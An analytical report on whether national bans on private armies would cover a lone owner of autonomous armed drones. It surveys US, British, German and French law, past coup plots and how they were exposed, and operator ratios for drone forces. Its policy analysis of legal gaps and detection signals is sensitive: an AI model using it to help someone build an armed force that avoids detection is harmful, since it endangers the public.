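# Enforcing bans on private armies when machines replace soldiers

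## What do bans on private armies prohibit?

A private army is an organised armed force that answers to a private person, group or company rather than a state. Political militias, mercenary units, a drug cartel's gunmen and an armed force run by a company all count. A licensed guard outside a bank does not, because the state sets limits on his work and can withdraw his licence.

States forbid private armies because someone who commands enough armed people can ignore the courts, frighten voters and officials, or try to seize power. Britain's *Public Order Act 1936* covers private forces that take over the work of the police or the army, and those that use or display physical force for a political end. The Act's long title describes its target as "associations of military or similar character" maintained by private persons.

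The word "associations" is important there. For most of history, fielding a force of any size took a lot of people, and the lawmakers who wrote the bans could take that for granted. Drones and robots that fight with little human help make that assumption much less safe. Whether a ban still works then depends on its exact wording and on how investigators find out that a force exists.

### Detection, proof and suppression

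Enforcing a ban takes three steps. Detection means learning that a force exists or is forming. Proof means showing a court that particular people have committed a particular offence. Suppression means stopping the force from acting by arresting its members, seizing its weapons, freezing its money or dissolving the organisation.

Police may know about a militia for years without ever being able to prove a crime. A government may also stop a group without convicting anyone. In France, the president can dissolve an association by decree where there is a grave risk to public order, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The power comes from a law of 10 January 1936 on combat groups and private militias. It is meant to be exceptional because the constitution protects freedom of association.

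Governments have still used the 1936 law fairly often. *Tableau des dissolutions Loi de 1936* (2015) lists an estimated 124 dissolutions under the law and related texts. Groups challenged 39 of them and won 10 times. The list includes political movements as well as armed bands, and its first entry is a royalist league, the Ligue d'Action Française. It shows that a government can dissolve a group without first proving a crime, with judges reviewing the decision afterwards, but this kind of decree works only when there is an association to dissolve.

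Detection usually starts from a signal, meaning an observable trace of preparation that can lead investigators to a private army. The three classic signals are recruitment, training and arms purchases. Anyone the organisers try to recruit may refuse and then tell others. Training takes time and space and makes noise, and neighbours notice groups of people practising with weapons. Arms purchases pass through sellers, many of whom must keep records or ask for a licence. All three signals get stronger as a force grows, at least when the force consists of people, because organisers who want a thousand fighters must approach at least that many people, train a thousand of them and find a thousand weapons.

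### Autonomy and the operator ratio

How much machines change that arithmetic depends on how many people they need. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The operator ratio is the number of people needed to run a given number of machines in action, excluding those who build and maintain them.

Suppose someone wants a hundred armed drones in the air at once. If every drone needs a pilot watching through its camera, the owner has to find, train and trust a hundred pilots. If the drones fly themselves and one person can supervise twenty, the owner needs five people. If the software also picks and attacks the targets, one person may be able to launch all hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, and how many people real systems need is a harder question. The arms purchase is about the same size in each case, but in the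 last the owner has almost no one to recruit or train.

A lone owner doesn't need autonomy to use a large stock of drones, since one person could pilot ordinary remote-controlled drones one after another. But without autonomy, the owner would need other people to make many drones act together, which is when a collection of drones starts to resemble an army.

### What the bans require

The American federal offence, which Congress added in 1968, mostly concerns training. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Civil Disorders* (2023), 18 USC 231(a)(1) makes it a crime to teach or show "any other person" how to use or make a firearm or an explosive or incendiary device, or how to use a technique that can injure or kill. This applies only if the teacher knows, has reason to know or intends that someone will use the lesson unlawfully in a civil disorder. Section 231(a)(2) makes it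 a crime to transport such weapons, or manufacture them for transport in commerce, with the same state of mind about their use. The maximum sentence is five years.

The training offence requires at least two people, a teacher and a pupil, while one person can commit the transport and manufacture offence. Both depend on section 232's definition of a civil disorder as a public disturbance involving violence by "assemblages of three or more persons". Neither requires a chain of command or even a lasting group.

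State anti-paramilitary statutes may add to federal law, since Section 233 leaves state laws on the same subject in force. A state that copied the federal definition of a civil disorder would also have its threshold of three people, but one that banned unauthorised armed forces in other terms might not. The law for a single owner could therefore vary by state.

Britain's ban covers a broader range of group activity, but it also requires a group. Section 2 of the *Public Order Act 1936* applies to the members or adherents of an "association of persons, whether incorporated or not". If the aim is to usurp the functions of the police or the armed forces, the members need only be organised, trained or equipped for it. If the aim is political force, they must be organised and also either trained or equipped. A group that only hands out weapons, without training anyone, can therefore still fall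 under the ban. The Act sets no minimum number of members, though an association presumably needs at least two.

People commit the British offence if they take part in controlling or managing the association, or if they organise or train its members, but not merely by belonging to it. This is close to a rule about leadership, though it doesn't require a formal hierarchy. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and in England and Wales the Attorney General must consent before a prosecution can start. The Act does not extend to Northern Ireland.

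Germany's equivalent is section 128 of the criminal code, which was section 127 until October 2021. Older references may cite section 127, which now covers criminal trading platforms on the internet. Section 128 prohibits unlawfully forming or commanding a group that possesses weapons or other dangerous implements, joining one, or supporting one with weapons, money or other means. The maximum sentence is two years. Commanding is only one way to commit the offence, so the law doesn't require a chain of command. It doesn't require training either.

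A decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 19 August 2025 shows how little the German offence requires (BGH, 2025). The case concerned three men who had formed a group in February 2021 to prepare armed resistance to the state. They planned to make repeating crossbows and 9-millimetre pistols with 3D printers. They met regularly, held paramilitary exercises and divided up the work, with a trained metalworker doing much of the metalwork. By the time of the case, they had one working crossbow for the group's own use, which the leader kept in his flat. They also had some pistol parts and one finished pistol that was not intended for the group.

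The court held that three members can be enough, at least when they work together in the same place. It held that the group needs no common weapons store and no minimum share of armed members, but that members must have free access to the weapons and being armed must help to define the group. One crossbow met that test, partly because it was a prototype for a planned series.

France's ban is the strictest about structure. Articles 431-13 to 431-21 of the penal code deal with combat groups and dissolved movements (Segonds, 2021, *Groupes de combat et mouvements dissous (Art. 431-13 à 431-21)*). A combat group is a body of people who have weapons or access to them, are organised in a hierarchy, and are liable to disturb public order. The definition does not require training.

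### One owner and a thousand drones

One person could own a thousand armed drones, and software that can fly them and choose targets, without having accomplices or training anyone.

| Ban | Several people? | Training? | Chain of command? | The lone owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 USC 231(a)(1), United States | Yes: a teacher, a pupil, and a disorder involving three or more | Yes | No | Not covered |
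| 18 USC 231(a)(2), United States | Only in the expected disorder | No | No | Covered only if he expects a violent crowd to be involved |
| Section 2, *Public Order Act 1936*, Great Britain | Yes: an association | No, equipment can be enough | No, but the offence falls on managers, organisers and trainers | Not covered |
| Section 128 (formerly 127), Germany | Yes: three can be enough | No | No | Not covered |
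| Article 431-13, France | Yes | No | Yes | Not covered |

Nearly all of these bans require more than one person, so they don't cover someone who operates a thousand drones alone. Courts are unlikely to count drones as persons, members or adherents. Loading software onto the drones is also not teaching "any other person", even though engineers call the process that produces such software "training".

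The exception in the table is narrow because it covers only weapons meant to further a civil disorder, which requires a violent crowd. A drone carrying a bomb easily fits the American definition of an explosive device, and one person can manufacture or transport it. But it isn't covered if he plans to attack a government building by himself, with no crowd involved. It would be covered if he intended it for a riot that other people will start.

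Someone could have help and still fall below these thresholds. If one operator could handle 500 drones, two people could run the whole thousand, and two is still fewer than the number that satisfied the German court. A hired technician who believes he is assembling crop-spraying drones probably isn't a member of an armed group, because the German test depends on a purpose that the members share. The British wording applies to associations "whether incorporated or not", so a company whose staff knowingly run an armed force for it could well fall within section 2.

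The lone owner avoids the offences written for armies, but many other offences apply to one person, so he may still be breaking the law by keeping an army.

### The offences that remain

Explosives and weapons laws generally apply to whoever makes or holds the item, whether or not a group is involved. In the German case, the BGH upheld the metalworker's conviction for possessing part of a semi-automatic pistol, in addition to the group offences. In France, the *Code pénal* (Legifrance, 2022) refers to separate arms and explosives offences in the penal code itself, the defence code and the internal security code. A prosecutor in any of these countries would have ample grounds to charge someone who made or held a thousand drones with live explosives attached.

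US federal law also makes it illegal to operate a drone with a dangerous weapon attached, unless the operator has specific authorisation. *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019), a public warning from the FAA, the agency that regulates American airspace, explains that the ban comes from section 363 of a 2018 aviation law and that the civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation.

Two features limit section 363's use against a private army. First, it bans only the operation of armed drones, so keeping a thousand of them in a warehouse doesn't violate it. Second, the penalty is only money. If each of the thousand flew once and each flight counted as a violation, the total could reach $25 million, which may not be much to someone who can afford a thousand armed drones. The rule is most useful against test flights, because somebody might see one and the authorities would then have a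 violation before any attack. It doesn't help if the owner first flies the armed drones on the day of the attack.

Some laws also punish preparing an attack. Article 421-2-6 of the French penal code, in force since 2014, was written for people acting alone. It applies to someone who prepares certain violent crimes as part of an individual plan to seriously disturb public order through intimidation or terror. The prosecutor must show that the preparation involved dangerous objects and one further act from a list: scouting targets, training with weapons or learning to fly aircraft, regularly consulting websites that incite or defend terrorism (or holding documents that do), or travelling to a place where terrorist groups operate. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, well above those for the American, British and German offences already described.

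This comes much closer to covering a lone drone owner than any ban on private armies does, but the French Constitutional Council limited it in *Decision no. 2017-625 QPC of 7 April 2017* (2017). The Council struck out the words that made "searching for" dangerous objects count as preparation, because a search does not by itself show a will to commit the crime. It also ruled that the listed acts cannot prove intent on their own. Prosecutors need other evidence of intent, which the acts must then corroborate. A warehouse full of drones and a course of flying lessons would count as two material facts, but they would not be enough to prove intent.

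Autonomy also weakens the list. Someone whose drones fly themselves has less reason to learn to fly anything. He may still scout a target or read extremist material, so the offence keeps some use, but he no longer needs to do one of the things that would have exposed him.

### When possession has to carry the case

The German decision illustrates what an investigator loses when there is no group. The crossbow in the leader's flat was legal to make and own. It became part of a crime because three people had joined together for a purpose and the weapon was there to serve it. If the leader had acted alone, the crossbow would not have supported a charge of forming an armed group or of illegal possession.

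The sentences differed too. After the third man left in May 2021, the metalworker kept making pistol parts, and the trial court treated his holding of two finished parts as a separate possession offence. It fined him 60 daily rates, a German unit based on the offender's income, but the BGH dropped that count at the federal prosecutor's request. For the remaining offences, the three men received prison terms of two years and nine months, eighteen months and fifteen months, the last two suspended. The comparison is imperfect because the prison terms also covered founding a criminal organisation and making a firearm, and two pistol parts are very different from a thousand armed drones. Still, it suggests that the penalty can be small when all that remains of a case is the possession of an object at home.

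A possession case also tends to start later. The German offence was complete once the group had formed and had one usable weapon, while the pistols were still in pieces. A drone with no weapon fitted is a dual-use product, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and someone who owns a thousand of them could be running a light-show business. The law on explosives begins to apply when there are explosives, and a careful owner might not have any until he has nearly finished preparing. Controls on buying explosives and their ingredients can produce leads earlier, and they matter more when the other signals are weak.

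Replacing people with machines weakens proof of purpose most. People in a group have to tell one another what the group is for, and section 2 of the *Public Order Act 1936* makes what the managers, organisers and trainers say, write or do admissible as evidence of the purpose for which members were organised, trained or equipped. The three Germans left chat messages. Someone working alone may write nothing down and tell nobody, and no former member can testify against him. A prosecutor can try to infer purpose from quantity, since few people need a thousand drones, but that argument works better against a private individual than against a company with a plausible business.

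The group offences also carry investigative powers. Under the British Act, a High Court judge can grant a search warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence under section 2 and to expect evidence of it at a particular place. The court can also freeze an association's property and order the forfeiture of whatever remains after repaying its debts and innocent contributors. A person acting alone cannot commit the offence, so police cannot use that power to search him, and he has no association whose funds a court could freeze. Police would need a warrant on some other ground, such as suspected explosives, and to get one they would already have to know something about what was in the warehouse.

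## How have states found private armies, and does the size of the group matter?

States have mostly found private armies because someone who knew about them talked. The best-documented recent example is the March 2004 attempt to overthrow the government of Equatorial Guinea, a small oil-producing country in central Africa. Court records and newspapers cover almost every stage of the plot, and several governments heard about it weeks or months before any of them stopped it.

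Equatorial Guinea's lawyers later told an English court that about 70 former soldiers from South Africa were to fly to the capital, Malabo, and join an advance group of about 20. Together they would remove President Teodoro Obiang and replace him with an exiled opposition politician. Davis (2005), in *President of the State of Equatorial Guinea & Ors v Logo Ltd*, set out these claims without deciding whether they were true, because the hearing was only about whether the lawsuit could go ahead. The lawyers said planning began around March 2003, a year before the flight. The alleged leader was Simon Mann, a former officer in the SAS, a British special forces regiment. He was still denying any coup plot in 2005, although four other people had by then pleaded guilty in South Africa to offences connected with it.

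### The recruits who talked

Johann Smith was a private security consultant who had served in South Africa's 32 Battalion and in military intelligence. In 2007 he told a Pretoria court that he had learned in November 2003 that several of his former colleagues were involved in a coup plan. The Mail & Guardian's *Alleged coup plotters plead not guilty* (2007) identifies his source as another old colleague, known as Neto. The newspaper's earlier article, *Revealed* (2004), describes two informants, both recruited by Nick du Toit, the leader of the advance group.

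The organisers wanted men with combat experience, so they looked for them in a few old South African units where people knew one another. Smith heard the news because he had served with the people involved. In early 2004 Neto told him about the recruitment drive at a Pretoria hotel, complaining that he had missed it and would have to wait for the second batch.

Smith wrote a report in December 2003 and emailed it to Michael Westphal, a Pentagon official, and to two contacts in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In January he sent them a second report, which put the attack in mid-March. The reports named many of the South Africans who later went to prison. Smith told the Pretoria court that his first report had also gone to the South African government. He says that the British and American authorities never responded to him, and that the only action was an American freeze on Equatorial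 Guinean money at Riggs Bank.

But Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the British government had no record of officials receiving Smith's information before May 2004. Both accounts could be true, because Smith had written to his contacts' personal email addresses and they may not have passed the reports on. Symons said the Foreign Office received its first intelligence on 29 January 2004 from another government, which did not allow Britain to share it. Spanish media carried similar stories the next day.

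In response, British officials approached a man who had once worked with a private military company, but he claimed to know nothing. They also changed their travel advice and reviewed the plan for helping British citizens in an emergency. They did not warn Equatorial Guinea. Symons explained that, besides the promise of secrecy, the intelligence wasn't definite enough to show that a coup was likely, and Equatorial Guinea would already have seen the press reports. She added that the publicity made a successful coup less likely. Coup rumours were also common in the country, and one in October 2003 had come to nothing.

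These reasons have some merit, since a government that acted on every rumour of a coup would spend much of its time on false alarms. But Britain had much less at stake than Equatorial Guinea, whose government got no warning from London. Smith hadn't told it either, because he was afraid it would overreact.

The plotters also had an informant among their friends. Nigel Morgan, another security consultant, testified that he met Mann regularly and passed reports to a contact in South Africa's foreign intelligence service, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Did SA govt know of E Guinea coup plot?* (2007). Shortly before the arrests, one of the alleged planners gave Morgan a background paper on "assisted regime change". A witness who had arranged aircraft for the plot said that Morgan's information reached the president's office, but he had heard this only from Mann and Mann's assistant, according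 to the Mail & Guardian's *Mbeki's office informed of E Guinea coup, says witness* (2007).

At least some of the plotters knew that their plan had leaked. Smith testified that du Toit had access to his report and went ahead anyway, which Smith called an enigma.

### The weapons, the aircraft and the money

Mann's group ordered its weapons from Zimbabwe Defence Industries, a state-owned company. Prosecutors listed 61 AK-47 rifles, along with machine guns, grenades, mortars and a great deal of ammunition. The number of rifles was close to the number of men on the aircraft, so anyone who saw the order could have roughly estimated the size of the force.

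The Mail & Guardian's *Zim sold arms to 'mercenaries'* (2004) reports that the company took a $90,000 deposit on a total price of $180,000. The Independent reported that the prosecutor at Mann's trial said about $180,000 had already been paid. The company sold the weapons without an end-user certificate, the document that states who will finally use them.

It isn't clear whether the order helped to expose the plot. The prosecutor said that the sale was a trap. The Mail & Guardian was sceptical and reported suspicions that the company had made the deal without knowing what the weapons were for and had later tried to back out. If those suspicions were right, the plot's most conspicuous purchase alerted nobody at the time. Paperwork for arms sales gives a warning only when the seller insists on it, and this seller had a financial reason not to.

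On 7 March 2004 the recruits boarded a Boeing 727 at Wonderboom airport, near Pretoria. They cleared their papers at a second South African airport and flew on to Harare, where Mann and two colleagues were waiting to load the weapons. The aircraft carried 64 recruits, most of them former soldiers, and three crew. Zimbabwean authorities arrested all 70 people before anyone had loaded the weapons. South Africa's chief justice, Chaskalson (2004), recorded in *Kaunda and Others v President of the Republic of South Africa* that the men said they were on their way to guard mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The men had gone to court to make their government intervene on their behalf.

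Zimbabwe knew about the aircraft because South Africa had tipped it off. The South African government disputed this at first, but its counsel conceded it for the purposes of the men's case, according to *Affidavit*, a sworn statement by the men's lawyer, Griebenow. Equatorial Guinea's lawyers say that Angola had also warned their government, on 5 March. Police in Malabo arrested du Toit and the advance group within two days of the arrests in Harare.

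Letting the aircraft leave Wonderboom gave investigators an advantage, because the passengers there were unarmed men with a plausible story about a job in Congo, while at Harare they were about to collect mortars.

The prosecutions were still less successful than the arrests. A Zimbabwean court convicted Mann of attempting to buy firearms, not of organising a coup, and sentenced him to seven years, reduced to four on appeal. Most of the others spent more than a year in prison for immigration, aviation, firearms and security offences. When South Africa tried eight of them in 2007, the judge dropped the charges. He found credible evidence that the South African government had approved the coup or that the men believed it had, according to The Irish Times' *Coup plot charges dropped*. The government denied any knowledge of the plot, but most of the state's witnesses contradicted it. The early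 warnings may have helped the defence, because a government that has known about a plot for months without objecting can appear to have approved it.

Bank records became useful mainly after the arrests. Equatorial Guinea's lawyers asked courts in the Isle of Man, Jersey and Guernsey to order a bank to disclose the records of companies they linked to Mann. The orders in the Isle of Man and Jersey produced nothing useful. The bank handed over documents in Guernsey in May 2004. Bingham and Hoffmann noted in *Equatorial Guinea v. Bank of Scotland International* (2006) that the accounts had identified some of the people involved. The companies denied any part in a coup.

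One payment shows why money was a poor early signal. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, admitted paying $275,000 to charter a helicopter, the Mail & Guardian reported. He pleaded guilty under South Africa's anti-mercenary law but maintained that he had at first believed the helicopter was for humanitarian work, according to CBS News. It flew to Walvis Bay, Namibia, in mid-January 2004 and waited there for a cargo aircraft that never arrived, the Mail & Guardian reported. A bank clerk who saw the payment, or an airport worker who saw the helicopter, would have had no particular reason to suspect a coup unless they already knew about the plot.

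### Four other cases

Seychelles discovered a mercenary plot in November 1981 when an official searching bags at customs found an AK-47. Mike Hoare, a veteran mercenary, had flown in with 43 men posing as members of a beer-drinking club on holiday, with rifles hidden under false bottoms in their luggage. Nearly all of them had passed through customs before the official found the weapon. The men fought at the airport for hours, then hijacked an Air India aircraft and escaped to South Africa, where the police arrested them.

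Recruitment had produced a warning sign in that case too, as mercenary circles in several cities had heard about a large operation. The warning didn't help Seychelles, partly because the South African state was backing the plot and so had little reason to act on a tip.

The plot against Dominica, in the Caribbean, failed earlier that year because a supplier reported it. A group of mostly American white supremacists planned to sail from Louisiana and overthrow the prime minister, Eugenia Charles. To reach the island they had to approach someone with a boat, and the captain they asked went to the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms. Undercover agents joined the operation and arrested ten men in April 1981, before the boat had left.

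In May 2020 about 60 men, most of them Venezuelan exiles and deserters, tried to land in Venezuela from Colombia and capture President Nicolás Maduro. Two former American special forces soldiers were with them. The plan had been leaking for weeks, but the plotters went ahead despite the exposure, as in Equatorial Guinea. Colombian police had seized a load of rifles in March, a leading Venezuelan politician had discussed the plot on television, and the Associated Press had published a long account of it two days before the first boat arrived. Venezuelan officials said that they had infiltrated the group. Security forces killed several of the men and captured most of the rest.

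Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that large groups give themselves away. It had thousands of members, including scientists who could make the nerve agent sarin at its own compound, and it had started trying to manufacture rifles. Members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than 20 people in total. Police did not launch their large-scale raids on the movement until two days after the subway attack.

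Aum had less need of arms dealers, so that signal was weak, but there were others. People living near the compound complained about fumes in the summer of 1994, and police later found chemical traces of sarin production in the soil there. But the police moved slowly against a registered religious organisation. Most members knew nothing about the weapons, so the number of people who could have exposed the programme was far smaller than the membership. Those who did know had good reason to keep quiet, because they lived under close control in a group that had already murdered critics.

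### A model of exposure

A simple calculation shows why the number of people should matter. Suppose that N people know about a plan and that each has a chance p of exposing it, whether by informing the police, boasting or making a mistake. Each person then has a chance of 1 − p of not exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes the plan is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is:

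P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, a group of 70 has a 97% chance of exposure and a group of five has a 23% chance. These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody has measured p for private armies, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Chance that each person exposes the plan | 1 person | 5 people | 70 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 51% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 97% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |

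If each member had a 5% chance of exposing the plan, a group of 70 would very likely be discovered. A group of five would face the same risk only if each member had a 51% chance of exposing it.

Outsiders can make up part of the difference. Suppose that 20 suppliers each have a 1% chance of noticing and reporting something. The chance of exposure rises from 23% to 37% for the group of five, and by less than one percentage point for the group of 70. For someone acting alone, it rises from 5% to 22%, almost the same as for the group of five without suppliers. Reports from suppliers would therefore matter far more against a small group with a lot of equipment than they did against traditional mercenaries.

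The top row of the table also roughly shows what happens when governments ignore warnings. If each person has a 5% chance of giving a plot away but the authorities act on only one warning in five, the chance that a particular person gets the plot stopped is 1%. The group of 70 then has about an even chance of not being stopped. Smith's experience suggests that authorities could plausibly ignore that many warnings.

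The model's weakest assumption is that each member's chance of exposing the plan is independent of the others'. People in the same group share a leader, a level of discipline and often a fear of what happens to informers. Suppose half of all groups are so disciplined that nobody talks, while in the other half each person has a 10% chance of exposing the plan. The average chance per person is still 5%, but the chance of exposure for a group of 70 falls from 97% to 50%, while for a group of five it falls only from 23% to 20%. Aum would belong in the disciplined half. Large groups are still easier to find in this version, but by much less than under the basic formula.

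It is also hard to say who counts towards N. In the Equatorial Guinea case, the defence lawyer said that one of the eight men on trial believed he was going to build a prison, and that another had joined two hours before take-off, according to the Mail & Guardian. Legalbrief's *Alleged mercenaries 'may not have known of coup plot'* (2007) reported that Mann's former assistant could not rule out that all eight had been ignorant of the plot. Defendants have a clear motive to claim ignorance, but organisers also have good reason to keep recruits uninformed. If only 20 of 70 recruits knew the plan, and each had a 5% chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure would be 64%.

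Counting only the members of the force can also make N too low. Neto wasn't on the aircraft, yet he knew enough to warn Smith. Anyone who turns down the offer or is still waiting for a place belongs in N too. And p is probably higher in large groups, because an organiser who needs five people can choose relatives and old friends, but one who needs 70 has to trust people he barely knows. That would make the real gap between large and small groups wider than the formula gives.

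### Grimes's estimate

The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to estimate how long large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. His version also accounts for time. If each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance that it comes out within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

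Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators and arrived at about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a group of 70 would have roughly a one in 3,600 chance of exposure in its first year.

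That estimate of p is far too low for a mercenary plot, partly because Grimes counted about 30,000 people for the surveillance programme, roughly the agency's whole staff. Most of them presumably knew little about the programme, and counting people who know nothing lowers the estimate. They were also salaried employees of lawful institutions, while a recruit for a coup is hearing a stranger or an old comrade propose a serious crime.

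Critics have also objected that Grimes used only conspiracies that failed, which raises his estimate of p because the best-kept secrets are missing. In the first published version, some of his curves showed the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed falling as conspirators died, which is impossible, and the journal printed a correction. The basic point about numbers still holds, but his value for p can't be applied to private armies. His figure and the illustrative 5% differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the formula can't predict much without better data on the people involved.

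### Evidence from terrorist plots

The closest available data are on terrorism. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) examined 86 foiled and successful plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by the police or the public uncovered more than 80% of the foiled plots. Police found almost one in five by accident, while investigating a crime that seemed unrelated. People acting alone carried out nearly half of the successful plots.

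The New America Foundation reached a similar conclusion about where first clues come from in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014). It examined 225 people in the United States who had faced terrorism charges or had links to al-Qaeda and similar groups. Informants, community tips and targeted intelligence work started most of the investigations. Bulk collection of telephone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of them.

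This fits the model's prediction that small groups escape more often, but it isn't a clean test. Someone acting alone usually tries something simple, such as a shooting, which takes less time to prepare and has fewer ways to go wrong. He may succeed as much because the plan is simple as because he has no accomplices. FBI sting operations distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because an undercover agent may supply the accomplices and the fake bomb. Such a plot enters the data as foiled, though it might never have existed without the agent.

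People who act alone also tell others about their plans more often than the model assumes. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in 64% of cases the offender had told family or friends that he intended to engage in terrorism. A lone attacker may therefore know several people who could report him. Many of them evidently didn't, or didn't in time, and the same failure to act promptly on what people knew let the Equatorial Guinea plot get as far as Harare.

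All these datasets leave out undiscovered plots, including those that were quietly abandoned or are still being prepared. Small groups are probably more common among these missing cases, since they have fewer people to give them away, so the published figures may understate how often small groups avoid detection. The historical cases have the same bias. The plots in Equatorial Guinea, Seychelles, Dominica and Venezuela are famous partly because they failed in public.

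Terrorist plots are only a partial guide to private armies. Both need weapons and trust, and an informer can ruin either. But most terrorist plots involve a few people and end with one attack, while a private army usually has to keep operating, which means paying and training its members, storing its equipment and replacing its losses. The longer it operates, the more chances someone has to inform on it. Many private armies also don't try to hide. A militia that wants to frighten voters has to let them see it, and a cartel may rely on bribed officials more than on secrecy.

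An army of machines could have as few members as a terrorist cell but as much equipment as an army. Most of the risk of exposure would then come from outsiders. In the illustrative model, a lone owner who dealt with 200 suppliers, each with a 1% chance of reporting him, would face an 87% chance of exposure. If the suppliers sold ordinary parts and each had only a 0.1% chance of noticing anything, his chance of exposure would fall to 22%.

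## How many people does an automated armed force need?

In trials, one person can now control a hundred drones at once. But flying is a small part of an armed force's work, and machines have taken it over much faster than the rest. A single attack may need only a handful of people, but a force that fights every week or tries to run a town needs many more.

The table splits the work into eight stages. It describes the most advanced practice by late 2026, which was well ahead of what most armed forces did.

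| Stage | What machines did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | Wrote software and helped with engineering | Set the aims, tested the hardware |
| Building | Made parts | Did much of the assembly and checking |
| Transporting | Carried supplies over the last few kilometres | Loaded, drove and planned the rest of the journey |
| Launching | Took off and flew to an area in groups | Fitted batteries and weapons |
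| Choosing targets | Found targets and, rarely, chose them | Picked the area and usually approved the attack |
| Repairing | Reported faults | Replaced parts and recovered broken machines |
| Guarding | Watched with cameras and sensors | Answered alarms and decided whom to let in |
| Holding ground | Laid mines and covered positions with fire | Occupied buildings and dealt with residents |

### The crew behind one drone

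Large military drones need the most people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* reports that it takes about 170 people to keep one Predator or Reaper, both American armed drones, in the air around the clock. The Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, needed about 260, including about 160 to analyse its images. Those figures predate 2018, when the US Air Force retired the Predator, but RUSI, a British defence think tank, still puts older designs at up to 150 to 200 people each.

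Very few of these people are pilots. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 14 pilots and 14 sensor operators for a 24-hour patrol, along with 77 maintenance staff and a video crew of 30. Replacing every pilot with software would therefore remove fewer than one job in ten, though automating the video analysis might remove more. A private army could also do without much of this organisation, since it doesn't need to watch one area around the clock for months.

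It would more likely use FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small and cheap. The pilot flies the drone through its own camera, often straight into the target. Even these drones need a team. According to RSI Europe, a Lithuanian drone company, the central figure is the navigator, who watches the video feed and guides the pilot so that the pilot can concentrate on flying. Some Ukrainian crews also include a "spotter", who fits the explosive and works from the same position as the pilot, which brings the crew to three people for one drone in the air. Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) describes how the Ukrainian unit K-2 trains its spotters for two weeks.

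The team also relies on support staff. *What Russia's Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, describes a structure for the Rubicon units that has 54 teams for one-way attack drones. The support staff consist of 46 people in maintenance, 26 who handle munitions, 25 in transport and vehicle recovery, 15 in signals and 12 medics. That is 124 people, or more than two for every team.

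Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?* reports that Ukraine's drone programme has about 80,000 people and an estimated 25,000 to 40,000 active combat pilots. If the total includes the pilots, there are between 1 and 2.2 other people for each pilot. The estimate is rough, and some of the others may be instructors or administrators whom a private army wouldn't need.

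### One operator, many drones

How many machines one person can run depends mostly on how long each machine can manage alone. Engineers call the number "fan-out". Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the standard formula:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before it performs too badly. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must spend on it each time. A drone that needs one minute of attention and can then fly alone for nine has a fan-out of ten. An ordinary FPV drone needs its pilot all the time, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is one.

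The formula works only if the operator can attend to the machines in turn. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system for cargo drones in which the operator marks an area on a map, the software plans the routes, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. If a flight lasts 30 minutes and the last three need a pilot, the fan-out is ten, provided that the drones arrive one after another. If all ten arrive together, nine have no pilot. Staggered arrivals are fine for deliveries, and one of the first battalions to use the system doubled its deliveries within a month. The system is much less useful for an attack that depends on many drones striking at once.

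That requires the drones to do more by themselves. The American military research agency DARPA worked on this in a programme called OFFSET, planning for small infantry units that would use swarms of upwards of 250 air and ground robots. In its final field experiment, in November 2021, one operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator chose a tactic, such as scanning an area from above, and software divided the work among the vehicles, so the operator didn't steer them.

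The ratio of 174 vehicles to one person leaves out most of the team. Taranta and colleagues, who built the system at the defence company Northrop Grumman, also had a commander, an engineer who watched for faults, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and a visiting network engineer. Including the person already counted, the team had 13 or 14 people, or about one for every 13 vehicles. The core team were experts on the system. The "hostiles" were printed markers, and the robots' weapons were Bluetooth signals.

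A second OFFSET team had one person supervise more than 100 vehicles. Oregon State University, which took part, reported that the supervisor's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the supervisor still completed the missions. Such overloads would presumably matter more under enemy fire.

In combat, the ratio of machines to operators has been much lower. Swarmer, a company chaired by Erik Prince, the founder of the private military company Blackwater, makes software that coordinates groups of drones in Ukraine. According to DroneXL (2026), the software had run more than 100,000 combat missions by March 2026, and one operator could control 20 or more drones, though units usually flew fewer.

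*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical mission using the company Swarmer's software. It involved three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and a crew of three: an operator, a planner and a navigator. That is one person per drone, a third as many as in an FPV team with one drone in the air. Swarmer had tested the software with 25 drones and designed it for up to 690.

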